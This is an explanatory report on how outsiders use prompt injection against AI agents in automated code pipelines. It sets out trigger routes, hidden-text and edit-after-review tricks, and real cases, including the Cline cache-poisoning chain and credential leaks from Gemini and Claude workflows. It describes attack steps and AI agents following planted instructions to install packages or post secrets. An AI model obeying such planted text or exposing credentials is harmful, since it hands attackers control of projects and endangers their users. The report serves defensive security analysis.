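# How outside attackers reach AI models in automated pipelines, and what human approval changes

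## What must happen before an outsider's text can steer a model in a pipeline?

A pipeline is a series of automated steps. Software teams have long used pipelines to test, build and publish code. Many pipelines now include a language model that sorts incoming bug reports, reviews proposed changes or updates documentation, often with nobody watching. Much of what the model reads comes from strangers, because anyone can file a bug report on a public project. A stranger who words a report carefully may get the model to do something its owners never asked for.

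Much of the research on this problem concerns GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Each project has a *repository*, a folder containing its code and history. An *issue* is a discussion thread attached to the repository, usually a bug report or a request. A *fork* is someone's own copy of the repository, and a *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes, often from a fork, into the original. People can post *comments* on issues and pull requests, and those with some standing in the project sort them with *labels*, short tags such as "bug". A *maintainer* is someone allowed to change the repository and run its automation. An *outsider* is anyone without write access, though outsiders can normally still open issues, comment and send pull requests on a public repository.

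In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, a *workflow* is a pipeline that maintainers define in a file in the repository. A workflow's *trigger* is the event that starts a run, such as a new issue, a new comment or a time of day. In an *agentic workflow*, one of the steps is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or post comments. GitHub made its kit for building these generally available on 28 October 2026. Maintainers write what they want in plain English, and the kit compiles it into an ordinary workflow file (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitLab, a rival host, has a scheduled version in beta that can run as often as every 15 minutes, according to DQ Channels' *GitLab agentic automations*.

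### One run from start to finish

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example that labels new issues, adapted from one of OpenAI's public repositories.

When someone opens an issue and that event matches the workflow's trigger, GitHub starts a *runner*, usually a virtual machine that exists only for that run. According to Microsoft's threat intelligence team, the runner may receive the repository's contents, the text of the issue or pull request, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, depending on the configuration. An *access token* is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act with certain permissions. GitHub gives each run a token called the GITHUB_TOKEN, which may allow only reading or also writing. A *secret* is a credential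 that maintainers store with GitHub so that a workflow can use it without their writing it in the workflow file. The key for calling the model provider is a typical example.

The workflow then builds the prompt. In the labelling example, the maintainers wrote a few lines asking for suitable labels, with slots for the issue's title and body. Whatever the issue's author typed goes into those slots. The model reads the whole prompt, uses whatever tools the workflow allows, and returns a list of labels. A second job applies those labels to the issue.

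The outsider's text can affect this run at two points. It can steer the model while the model has access to tools, which Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent. It can also shape the model's answer, which a later step then acts on without checking it (Prompt-to-Script). The second job in the labeller is an ordinary script that applies whatever labels the list contains. A wrong label does little harm, but the same design could do more harm with a tool that edits files.

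### Why a model may follow a stranger's instructions

*Prompt injection* is text, placed in material a model reads, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Willison, who coined the term, explains the cause in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following. A maintainer's request and a stranger's bug report end up in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model directly into an embarrassing answer. He says developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

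He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text. A similar old attack on workflows, script injection, still causes damage. In April 2026 an attacker got a malicious release of the Python package elementary-data onto PyPI, the public index for Python software. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes a workflow that pasted the text of comments straight into a shell script, which is a list of commands for the machine. A crafted comment on a pull request therefore ran as commands, with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker committed a malicious file and pushed a release tag, and the project's own release pipeline published the package.

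That attack needed no language model, but it did need valid code, so a comment that the shell could not parse would have failed. Passing the comment to the script as a plain value prevents the attack, because the shell then never treats it as a command. An attack on a model works through what Wang and colleagues call semantic influence rather than syntactically valid code, and a polite paragraph about labelling policy may be enough. There is also no equivalent fix, since a model has no separate channel in which text reliably counts as data. Filters help somewhat, but an instruction can be phrased in endless ways, and Willison points out that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security.

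The attacker also gives up certainty, because a model may ignore the planted sentence or refuse to follow it, whereas a shell runs any valid command it receives.

### Four conditions for harm

An outsider's text does harm in a pipeline only when four things hold together:

1. A run starts.
2. The outsider's text reaches the model.
3. The model complies.
4. The run holds powers worth abusing.

The attack fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Each condition depends on a different part of the system, and a defender can work on each separately.

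The first depends on the platform's rules about events, which can be surprisingly detailed. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, built a framework that carries out injection attacks on real GitHub workflows in throwaway repositories. One of their attacks, which seemed sound in theory, relied on a trigger that fires when another workflow finishes. In live tests, the target workflow never ran for a pull request from an outside fork, because in that case GitHub leaves blank a field that the workflow needed.

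For the second condition, the obvious carriers are titles, descriptions and comments. Text that no human reader sees is a less obvious one. Microsoft found injection attempts inside HTML comments, which are markup that a browser hides when it displays an issue. The model receives the raw text, including the hidden part, so a maintainer can read an issue on screen, find nothing odd, and still miss text that the model will read.

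Whether the model complies depends partly on its training and partly on where the text appears. Isbarov and colleagues say that leading models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description. But agent software loads certain files in the repository as *operator-level instructions*, meaning guidance from the owner that ranks above ordinary input. If a pull request adds or changes such a file and the workflow copies the proposed version onto the runner, the software loads the outsider's text as if the owner had written it, so resistance to instructions in the description offers little protection.

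The fourth condition covers Willison's best-known idea, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch the data and deliver it to them. Even when a repository's code is public, the run's credentials are private, and those are what a thief wants. In November 2026 an attacker with stolen GitHub accounts (so not an outsider in the sense used here) pushed credential-stealing code into tens of thousands of repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) explains that workflow jobs are attractive targets because they often hold keys to cloud accounts and package registries. An agent that can post a public comment already has a way to send data out.

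The trifecta describes theft, but a pipeline can also do damage when nothing is stolen. Isbarov and colleagues give the examples of an agent that approves a malicious pull request or puts a backdoor into the build configuration. Microsoft recommends a broader test, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is sensible, but it only limits the harm, because a labeller with no access to anything sensitive can still apply the wrong labels.

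An attack can fail even when the model follows the injected instruction, because the model may not have access to anything worth stealing. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 attack channels, 14 of which had succeeded on live GitHub workflows, through three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Two of the simulators missed all 14 successful attacks, and the third missed 10. In the missed cases, the model followed the injected instruction but found nothing, because the simulated machine lacked a credential that the real runner keeps on disk.

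This also explains why repairs usually restrict what a model can do. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft holes he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes did not make the model harder to persuade. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that GitHub's agents likewise run with read-only access by default, while separate jobs, each with its own narrow permissions, do the writing. These protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant write permission directly or add custom jobs.

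### Starting a run and supplying its text

It is easy to treat the first two conditions as one, because a single act can satisfy both. Opening an issue starts the labeller and fills its prompt. But starting a run and supplying its text are separate powers, and different people can hold them. A maintainer who adds a label to a stranger's issue may start a run that reads the stranger's words. A nightly run may read a comment from last week whose author triggered nothing at all. (These differences give the main routes of attack, which the next section sorts out.)

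GitHub's controls mostly concern the first power. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators decide who may trigger workflows and which events may do so. By default, everyone with write access can trigger them, but administrators can now let someone contribute code without letting them run anything. Such a rule is a *gate*, a check that decides whether a run may start or whether its result may take effect. It checks the person or the event but not the text, so a run that a trusted maintainer starts can pass the gate and still feed an outsider's paragraph to the model. Isbarov and colleagues make the same point about manual approval. A maintainer can block the attack by withholding approval, but granting it restores the exposure.

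### Two triggers with nearly the same name

How much a run can do depends heavily on its trigger. A notorious example is the pair `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, which both respond to pull requests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ when the pull request comes from a fork.

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The proposed merge, which the outsider controls | The repository's own default branch |
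| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | Read and write, unless maintainers narrow it |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets |
| Code on the runner after a default checkout | The outsider's proposed version | The repository's own version |

Under `pull_request`, the outsider can rewrite the file that defines what the run will do, so GitHub withholds the credentials. Under `pull_request_target`, the instructions come from the default branch, the project's main line, which outsiders cannot change, so GitHub can provide secrets for chores such as labelling contributions or posting test results. But if a workflow author tells a `pull_request_target` run to fetch and execute the outsider's code, for instance by running its tests, that code has the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and Fiedler and Larson count the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics,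 another Python package, among the incidents that began with a `pull_request_target` workflow.

The safety of `pull_request_target` depends on inspecting an outsider's code as data without executing it, and GitHub advises workflow authors to ensure this. A language model that reviews a pull request does inspect it as data, but it may also act on a sentence it finds there. An agentic workflow can therefore avoid a pwn request and still give an outsider's text to a model that runs alongside the project's secrets.

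Developers of AI reviewers also have a reason to pick the riskier trigger, `pull_request_target`. Calling a commercial model generally requires a key, which is a secret, and `pull_request` withholds secrets from forks. Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks could use the repository's secrets. Their Gemini results therefore apply to projects that have made the same change, not to the workflow as Google supplies it.

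GitHub has been restricting the second trigger, `pull_request_target`. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step, which copies code onto the runner, that refuses the most common ways of fetching a fork's code under this trigger. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that public repositories would block the trigger from that date unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. The checkout change does little to protect an agent that reads a pull request's title and description directly from the event, since no checkout is involved. The default block does stop such a run, but only for this trigger. A workflow that starts on a new comment still runs with the repository's token and secrets, as Fiedler and Larson warn, and anyone who can comment can start it unless the workflow checks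 who wrote the comment.

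## What are the routes in, and how do they differ?

An outsider can reach a model most directly when a comment from any stranger starts the workflow. Some projects let only maintainers start the agent, so the outsider has to wait until a maintainer acts or a later run reads the outsider's comment. A defence that works in one of these situations may do nothing in another.

### Direct and indirect triggering

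A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for both GitHub and n8n, a service that links business applications into automated workflows. The attacker is an external user with no role in the project. On GitHub, they also don't belong to the organisation behind the repository. On n8n, they cannot run, edit or approve a workflow, but can submit a form or send an e-mail that the workflow processes. The attacker wants the agent to leak credentials, read or change data that outsiders cannot reach, or send requests to a connected service.

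Fendley and colleagues distinguish two settings. In *direct triggering*, an ordinary action such as posting a comment starts the workflow and supplies the text the agent reads. In *indirect triggering*, only an authorised user can start the workflow. That user reviews or responds to an outsider's text and starts the agent, which processes the text.

Fendley and colleagues also describe two ways to exploit indirect triggering. An *Invisible Prompt* is text that the authorised user is unlikely to notice but that the model still reads. It may sit in an HTML comment, in a collapsed section of the page, or in characters that take up no space on the screen. In a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) attack, the outsider starts with harmless text and changes it after a person or program has checked it but before the agent retrieves it, perhaps by editing a comment or pushing new code to the branch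 behind a pull request. The interval between the check and the model's reading is the *check-to-use gap*. They place both attacks under indirect triggering, rather than in a third setting, because each is a way past an authorised person's review.

In "indirect triggering", "indirect" refers to who starts the run, whereas in *indirect prompt injection* it refers to how the text reaches the model. Indirect prompt injection is an older and broader term for instructions that an attacker places in third-party material, such as a web page, for a model to retrieve. If a stranger's issue sets off an automatic labeller, the triggering is direct but the prompt injection is indirect. If the stranger instead types instructions into a chat window that feeds an n8n workflow, both are direct.

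This report uses two plainer terms to avoid the clash in terminology. With an *immediate trigger*, the outsider's own action starts the run. With a *human-mediated trigger*, an authorised person's action, such as applying a label, starts a run that processes the outsider's text.

### Text that waits for a later run

*Planted text* is anything an attacker writes and leaves where a model will read it, now or later. In *deferred reading*, a later run reads planted text, but planting the text did not start that run. An example is a nightly run that reads every open issue. Neither earlier term fits this case, because the outsider did not start the run and no maintainer chose the outsider's issue for it.

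In deferred reading, nobody picks out the issue that contains the planted text. The agent reads it along with other material, during a run that may cover the whole backlog or concern somebody else's bug. A long delay alone does not make a case deferred reading. If a maintainer labels a three-week-old issue and the label starts an agent, the trigger is human-mediated, because the maintainer picked out that issue.

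Examples of deferred reading appear in the work of Isbarov, Wang and Fendley and their colleagues, though they do not name it as a class. Wang and colleagues found one in an official sample workflow for Google's Gemini agent. The workflow ran on a schedule, collected issues from the repository and put their titles and bodies into a prompt. Isbarov and colleagues mention another when they discuss a filter that admits only trusted authors. If a maintainer merged a malicious guidance file before the project adopted the filter, the filter does not block that file.

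### Four ways in which routes differ

The routes differ in who starts the run, whether that person sees the text the model will read, how long that text exists before the model reads it, and how it enters the model's context.

The routes differ in **who or what starts the run**, which may be the outsider, a maintainer, a timer or another automated process. Platform permission rules usually depend only on this.

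A maintainer who starts a workflow may have seen the wrong version of the text or only part of it. This can happen because some text is hidden, because it is edited after the maintainer reads it, or because outsiders can write in many places. Fendley and colleagues list the fields that an outsider controls for each kind of GitHub event. For a pull request, these include the title, description, branch name, commit messages, file names and file contents. The list also includes the name and description of a fork. A maintainer may read a pull request's description carefully and never look at the branch name, but a workflow can pass either to a model.

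Routes differ in **how long the text waits** between being planted and being read. This wait is different from the check-to-use gap, which is the time between approval and reading. Suppose an outsider posts a comment on Monday, a maintainer approves a run on Thursday, and the agent reads the comment two minutes later. The text has waited three days, but the check-to-use gap is two minutes. In deferred reading there may be no check, and so no gap. A long wait gives maintainers more time to notice the text. It also gives them time to add new agents, so the run that reads the text may have powers that no run had when the outsider wrote it.

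**How the text enters.** In the simplest arrangement, the workflow copies an issue's title and body into the prompt. The maintainers control the surrounding text, and they can shorten the copied text or put a warning above it. Alternatively, the workflow gives the agent only an issue number, and the agent fetches the text with a tool. Wang and colleagues recommend this as the safer pattern, provided that the agent can use only a narrow command for fetching. It keeps a stranger's words out of the instructions the maintainers wrote, but the model still reads them. It also removes the flow from an event field into a prompt that their scanner detects. An agent that fetches an issue gets the issue's current text, whereas a copy taken from the event record contains the text as it was when the event occurred.

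Text can also enter as operator-level instructions, through a guidance file in the repository. In most of Isbarov and colleagues' paired tests, an instruction that failed in a pull request's description succeeded when placed in such a file. How text enters is largely independent of who starts the run, so a guidance file can be read in a run that is triggered immediately or in a later one.

### One hostile issue in an imaginary repository

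Suppose a small project called Tidebook publishes a library for reading tide tables. It has four agentic workflows. A labeller runs on every new issue. A fixer, which can write to the repository, starts when someone applies the label "agent-fix". A reviewer reads each pull request. A digest agent summarises all open issues at two each morning and posts the summary publicly.

An outsider opens an issue about a real bug in Tidebook, which gives the wrong time for high water at Brest. Below the report, the outsider adds a sentence asking any automated assistant to include the run's credentials in its reply.

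The labeller starts within moments, and its template copies the whole issue into the prompt. This is an immediate trigger, so the text reaches the model before any maintainer has seen it. But the labeller's only credential in Tidebook is the key for calling the model, and it can only return a list of labels, so it isn't very useful to the outsider.

The fixer is a better target. It has a human-mediated trigger: it starts when a maintainer confirms the bug and applies the "agent-fix" label. The sentence is in plain view, so the maintainer has a fair chance of stopping the attack, but may have skimmed a long report or mistaken the sentence for a clumsy request for diagnostic information.

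The outsider is more likely to succeed if they hide the instruction in an HTML comment. The maintainer might then read all the visible text, correctly judge the bug report to be genuine, and run the fixer on text that includes the hidden instruction.

The outsider could also post a clean issue, wait for the label to appear, and then add the sentence before the fixer fetches the issue. The maintainer checked the original text, including any hidden parts, but the model reads the edited version.

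Now suppose no maintainer touches the issue. At two in the morning, the digest agent fetches every open issue, including the one about Brest, and reads the sentence. A rule limiting who may start workflows doesn't help, because a timer started this run. The digest is public, so it also gives the outsider a place to collect the credentials.

The outsider needs a pull request to plant operator-level instructions, because an issue cannot add a file to the repository. The pull request fixes the tide bug and puts the same sentence into a guidance file. If Tidebook's reviewer copies the proposed version onto the runner, the agent software loads the sentence at once, which is again an immediate trigger. If a maintainer merges the pull request without noticing the extra file, later runs load the sentence too, including runs that deal with other people's issues. The original pull request is then a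 case of deferred reading.

| Route | Who starts the run | What that person sees | How long the text waits | Control that acts on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate trigger | The outsider | Their own text, before any maintainer has looked | Usually minutes or less | A rule on who may start the run |
| Human-mediated trigger, text in plain view | A maintainer | All of the text, if they read it | Until the maintainer acts | The maintainer's refusal to start the run |
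| Human-mediated trigger, hidden text | A maintainer | The page without its hidden parts | Until the maintainer acts | Removing hidden text, or showing the maintainer the raw version |
| Human-mediated trigger, text edited after the check | A maintainer | An earlier version | The edit may be only seconds old | Giving the model the exact version that the maintainer checked |
| Deferred reading | A timer, or someone dealing with other business | Often none of the planted text | Hours to months | Limits on which stored text a run may read |

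Reducing what a run can do helps in every row of the table. The table leaves out one common measure, a warning in the prompt. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes a workflow from a repository of specifications for Microsoft's Azure cloud services, which includes a warning that the agent should treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never carry out arbitrary instructions from it. Such a warning may make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't change who can start the run or what text reaches the model. Wang and colleagues don't count such warnings as guards, because the model reads the warning and the attack together.

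### Three studies, three boundaries

Researchers disagree about what counts as a route in for outsiders when a maintainer must act before the outsider can reach the agent. Tidebook's fixer is a good test case because only someone trusted to apply labels can start it.

Isbarov and colleagues would leave the fixer out of their study because they examine only agents that respond to outside contributions without anyone's approval. They treat approval as a different way of deploying an agent, so they don't give a success rate for it alongside the defences they measured. They reason that withholding approval stops the attacks only by denying the contributor the automatic review that the workflow was supposed to provide.

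Wang and colleagues' scanner would examine the fixer and then clear it. The scanner traces an outsider's text through a workflow, then discards any path that an effective guard blocks. The guards it recognizes include lists of permitted users, checks on an author's relationship to the project, trusted labels and maintainer approval. Discarding blocked paths removed 362 of the 881 workflows in which the scanner had found a path, mostly because of access settings in the reusable component that runs the agent.

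It is practical for a scanner to stop there, because a workflow file shows that a label is necessary but not whether a maintainer will notice a hidden sentence before applying the label. In their results, "guarded" therefore means only that an outsider cannot start the run alone. The term does not cover what the model will read after somebody else starts it.

Fendley and colleagues would still include the fixer, and one of their published cases closely resembles it. Streamlit, a widely used toolkit for building data applications, had a workflow that started an agent when someone labelled an issue. The prompt contained a safeguard, but the researchers still produced an attack that made the agent leak credentials. They ran their tests in private copies of repositories with made-up secrets. Their report of the flaw earned a bounty.

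Their search for vulnerable workflows is narrower than their threat model. JAW, the software they built, checks whether an outsider's event can reach an agent without a maintainer's approval. Its list of events includes labelled issues, whose title and body the attacker controls, so it can find a workflow like Streamlit's. It would probably not count a workflow that waits for a formal approval, even though the threat model covers both kinds.

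Fendley and colleagues also recommend maintainer approval as a defence, along with fewer credentials for the agent and tighter limits on what it can send out. Approval helps because it removes the immediate trigger, which is the outsider's easiest route, although attackers can still use hidden text and later edits.

Wang and colleagues' boundary suits an estimate of how many repositories a stranger could attack now without anyone's help. Fendley and colleagues' boundary is better for a maintainer deciding whether the fixer needs more protection, because the fixer has write access and an outsider's text still reaches it. The different boundaries are also one reason the two papers' totals cannot be compared directly.

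### When one run starts another

The classification works best when a defender applies it to each run, because a single attack may pass through several runs. Suppose Tidebook's labeller can choose from every label in the project, including "agent-fix", and the outsider now writes a sentence asking for that label. The model includes the label in its answer, and the next job applies it. If the platform lets a label applied by an automated account trigger a workflow, the fixer starts.

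The labeller had an immediate trigger, and an automated process started the fixer. Tidebook's maintainers chose a label as the gate because they expected a person to apply it, but no maintainer took part. A label is good evidence of a human decision only if people alone can apply it. A fairly simple repair is for Tidebook to give the labeller a fixed list of permitted labels that leaves out "agent-fix".

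Checking the labels may not be enough, though. The Gemini sample workflow that Wang and colleagues examined checked the labels in the model's answer, but it didn't check that the issue number in the answer belonged to one of the issues it had collected. A hostile issue could therefore cause the workflow to relabel a different issue or pull request. In a project where labels start agents, an outsider could use this to start an agent on an item that a maintainer would regard as harmless.

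Some agent software lets a workflow's author choose which automated accounts can start the workflow. Wang and colleagues found such settings in the GitHub components that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their coding agents. In a chain like Tidebook's, this setting matters more than the list of permitted people, because one of the project's own automated accounts applies the label.

Logs can also carry an attacker's instructions from one workflow run to another. Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack in which a pull request adds a failing test with the attacker's instructions in its error message. The message goes into the test log, which a second workflow passes to an agent that repairs failures. When the researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag onto unreviewed code in all five attempts. When they ran it from an outside fork, the second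 workflow never started, for the platform reason described earlier, so only an attacker with permission to push code could use this chain.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) argues more generally that an agent that can start pipelines gains the use of their powers, which often exceed its own, and that a chain of triggers may bypass the approval normally required before a deployment. Goel gives a hypothetical example of an agent that reads a pull request, follows instructions in a code comment and deploys to production without approval. Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent that had a tool for running pipelines, but it tested whether pipeline scripts would leak secrets, not whether a chain of triggers could bypass an approval. The mechanism is plausible, but as the failed attack from a fork illustrates, a platform rule can break such a chain at any step.

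A single run can also combine features of two routes. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow for Cline, a coding agent, that starts whenever anyone mentions the agent in a comment and then gives it the body of the issue to analyse. An outsider can plant an issue, wait several weeks and then post the comment that starts the run. It makes sense to class this as an immediate trigger, even though the delay resembles deferred reading, because the outsider starts the run and a rule on who may start the agent would stop the attack. If a maintainer mentions the agent on the same issue, the trigger becomes human-mediated and the rule no longer helps.

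## What happens when an outsider can start the run?

Tidebook's labeller ran on every new issue but had access to almost nothing worth stealing. Cline, the company behind the coding agent of the same name, had a real triage workflow that looked nearly as harmless. That workflow probably gave an attacker the means to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software in February 2026.

### From an issue title to Cline's releases

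Cline's maintainers added the workflow on 21 December 2025 to analyse and reply to incoming issues. Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan saw that a stranger could use it to reach Cline's release system. He describes each step of the attack in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

Cline's workflow ran when someone opened a GitHub issue. It used Claude Code Action, an Anthropic component that runs the Claude Code agent inside GitHub Actions. The component normally runs only for people with write access, but Cline had set the `allowed_non_write_users` option to an asterisk, which admits anyone with a GitHub account. The workflow then copied the issue's title into the prompt.

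The agent could edit files, fetch web pages and use Bash, a program that runs commands on the machine. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool error, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to be in Cline's repository, but it led to a commit in a fork, because GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original project's address. Installing the package automatically ran a script inside it. The script's contents were never in Claude's input, so they could not trigger a refusal.

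The outsider could now run any code on the runner, but the runner had few permissions. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, and the only other secret was the key for calling Anthropic's models. Someone reviewing only this workflow might have concluded that a stolen API key was the worst that could happen.

The way out was the *cache*, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded packages so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. Khan describes four steps:

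1. The attacker's code gets access to the cache. Any workflow can write to it, even one with no caching step, and workflows that run on the default branch share the same one.
2. The code fills the cache with junk. It can't overwrite existing entries, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete them, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries once the total passes 10 GB. The code then saves poisoned files under the names that have become free.
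3. Cline's nightly release workflow starts at about two in the morning, UTC, and restores its packages from the cache. The attacker's code now runs there.
4. The nightly workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline's software, and the code sends them out.

On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub made the second step much easier. It had been clearing overfull caches only once every 24 hours, but now began clearing them immediately. An attacker could then flood the cache and plant the replacements within minutes, in a single run.

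The tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also publish production versions. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute code-editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, the public index for JavaScript software, a token can be tied to a package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases of its command-line tool. Cline's production workflow didn't use the cache, and Cline told Khan that it required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a nightly token could publish a production version without running that workflow.

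### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first part of this chain. He mirrored Cline's repository, turned on extra logging, supplied his own API key and opened issues in the mirror. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before Cline added the workflow, installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made. He inferred the rest of the chain from Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research on caches. He had already published Cacheract, a tool that automates cache poisoning, and had used the technique in reports to other projects.

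He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by e-mail. He tried three more times to reach someone, then published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had probably already got in. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructed the attacker's actions from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, using an AI tool for part of the work. On 28 January an account named glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first i, opened a hostile issue on Cline's real repository. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

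The hostile issue's original title closely followed one that Khan had used in his tests. His mirror was public, so anyone could have read his test issues from 2 January onward. The hostile issue appeared twelve days before Khan's blog post, so the attacker could not have learned the trick from the post, as many people first assumed.

| Step | What Khan did | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
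| A hostile title makes Claude install a package | Ran it in a mirror, successfully each time | The issue of 28 January, which Bargury recovered from GH Archive |
| Code on the runner poisons the cache | Described it | Failures in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, with traces typical of Cacheract |
| The nightly run gives up the publishing tokens | Described it | An anonymous e-mail of 10 February claiming to hold working tokens |
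| Someone publishes an unauthorised release | Warned of it | Version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, on 17 February |

The evidence fits Khan's chain well but has gaps. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the token. Even Rizwan, who had access to Cline's side of the story, describes the cache poisoning as something an attacker could have done. When Khan noticed the odd failures in the nightly runs, he called the triage workflow only the most obvious way in.

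At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, except that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that the user had not asked for. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that the release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period. Cline's editor extension, which has millions of users, was unaffected.

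Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter making a point. That is a reasonable guess, since the payload did no damage and the same account had just been probing a test repository in which the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. The access was dangerous whatever the motive, because the same token could have published a program that stole credentials from everyone who installed it.

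Cline had tried to cancel the exposed token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. Staff then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it didn't list the exposed token. The next day Khan forwarded the anonymous e-mail, whose sender said the npm and OpenVSX credentials still worked. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced everything, but after the release it admitted to Khan that it had been wrong about npm.

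Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and says any future ones will have read-only access and no shell. Workflows that publish software no longer use the cache. Releases to npm now use a short-lived proof of which workflow is running, so there is no permanent token to steal. Staff who cancel a credential must test that it no longer works. Khan also recommended publishing nightly builds under a separate identity, so that an attacker who got into the nightly workflow could not change the version most people use.

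Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell and untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is slightly too strong, since a model can refuse, but it is safer for defenders to plan as if it were true. Claude didn't refuse in any of Khan's tests, and installing a missing package is a routine task for coding agents.

### The Gemini case behind PromptPwnd

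The pattern was public before anyone attacked Cline. The security company Aikido named it PromptPwnd in December 2025. The main example in Daelman's *PromptPwnd* is the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where Google used Gemini to triage issues.

Opening an issue started the workflow, which put the issue's title and body into the prompt. For its test, Aikido wrote an issue about a broken login button and added a passage made to look like an addition to the agent's own guidance file. The passage contained an instruction to put an API key and a GitHub token into the text of the issue. Gemini did so, and anyone able to view the issue could then have read both. The run also held a Google Cloud token, which Daelman says the same method could have exposed. Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within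 four days of the report.

Google's engineers had stored the title and body as plain values, which is the standard precaution against script injection. This did not protect Gemini, which still received the same text in its prompt.

They had also given the agent far fewer tools than Cline did. It could print text and view, edit or comment on issues. That is a modest list for a triage agent, but because the agent could access the credentials, the attacker needed only its ability to edit an issue.

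Aikido's broader claims need more caution. Daelman lists four affected products: Gemini CLI, Claude Code Action, OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent, and GitHub AI Inference, a component for calling models from a workflow. The post demonstrates the attack only on Gemini CLI. For the other three, it names risky settings but gives no steps another researcher could repeat.

For Claude Code Action, the risky setting is the asterisk that Cline later used. Daelman reports that in Aikido's tests an attacker who could start such a run could "almost always" obtain a privileged GitHub token, but gives no number of attempts. Khan's tests and the attack on Cline have since supported the general warning. The Codex claim is weaker, because a maintainer would have to loosen both the limit on who may start the agent and the protection that stops the agent from gaining administrator rights on the runner.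 GitHub AI Inference is exposed only if the maintainer switches on its access to GitHub's tools.

Aikido also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected and calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind. It doesn't name the companies, and Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploits, some of which needed a collaborator's permissions. The Gemini test used a real workflow design, but in a private copy. The flaw is still real, and Google evidently took it seriously, but PromptPwnd is good evidence about only one workflow and a well-founded warning about others.

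### A pull request title and a fake instruction section

In April 2026 Aonan Guan published attacks on three more agents, having worked on two of them with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, says that in two of these cases the outsider needed no help from the project's staff. (The third, GitHub's Copilot agent, starts only when someone assigns it an issue.)

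One target was Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's component for checking pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title into the prompt and started Claude with no limits on its tools. It also passed Claude all of the run's *environment variables*, named values where workflows commonly keep keys. Guan opened a pull request and used its title to tell Claude to list the programs running on the machine and those variables. Claude reported the keys it found as a security finding, which the workflow posted as a comment on the pull request.

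Restricting the runner's internet access would not have prevented this, because the reviewer needed access to GitHub to post its findings. The keys also appeared in the run's log. Guan considers collecting them there less noticeable, because few maintainers read their logs.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* says that opening a pull request is enough to set off an agent. But by default, a run for a pull request from a fork gets no secrets. Guan acknowledges this but adds that some projects do supply them, for instance through `pull_request_target`. A stranger could therefore attack some users of the component, but a project with GitHub's default settings was much safer than the headlines implied.

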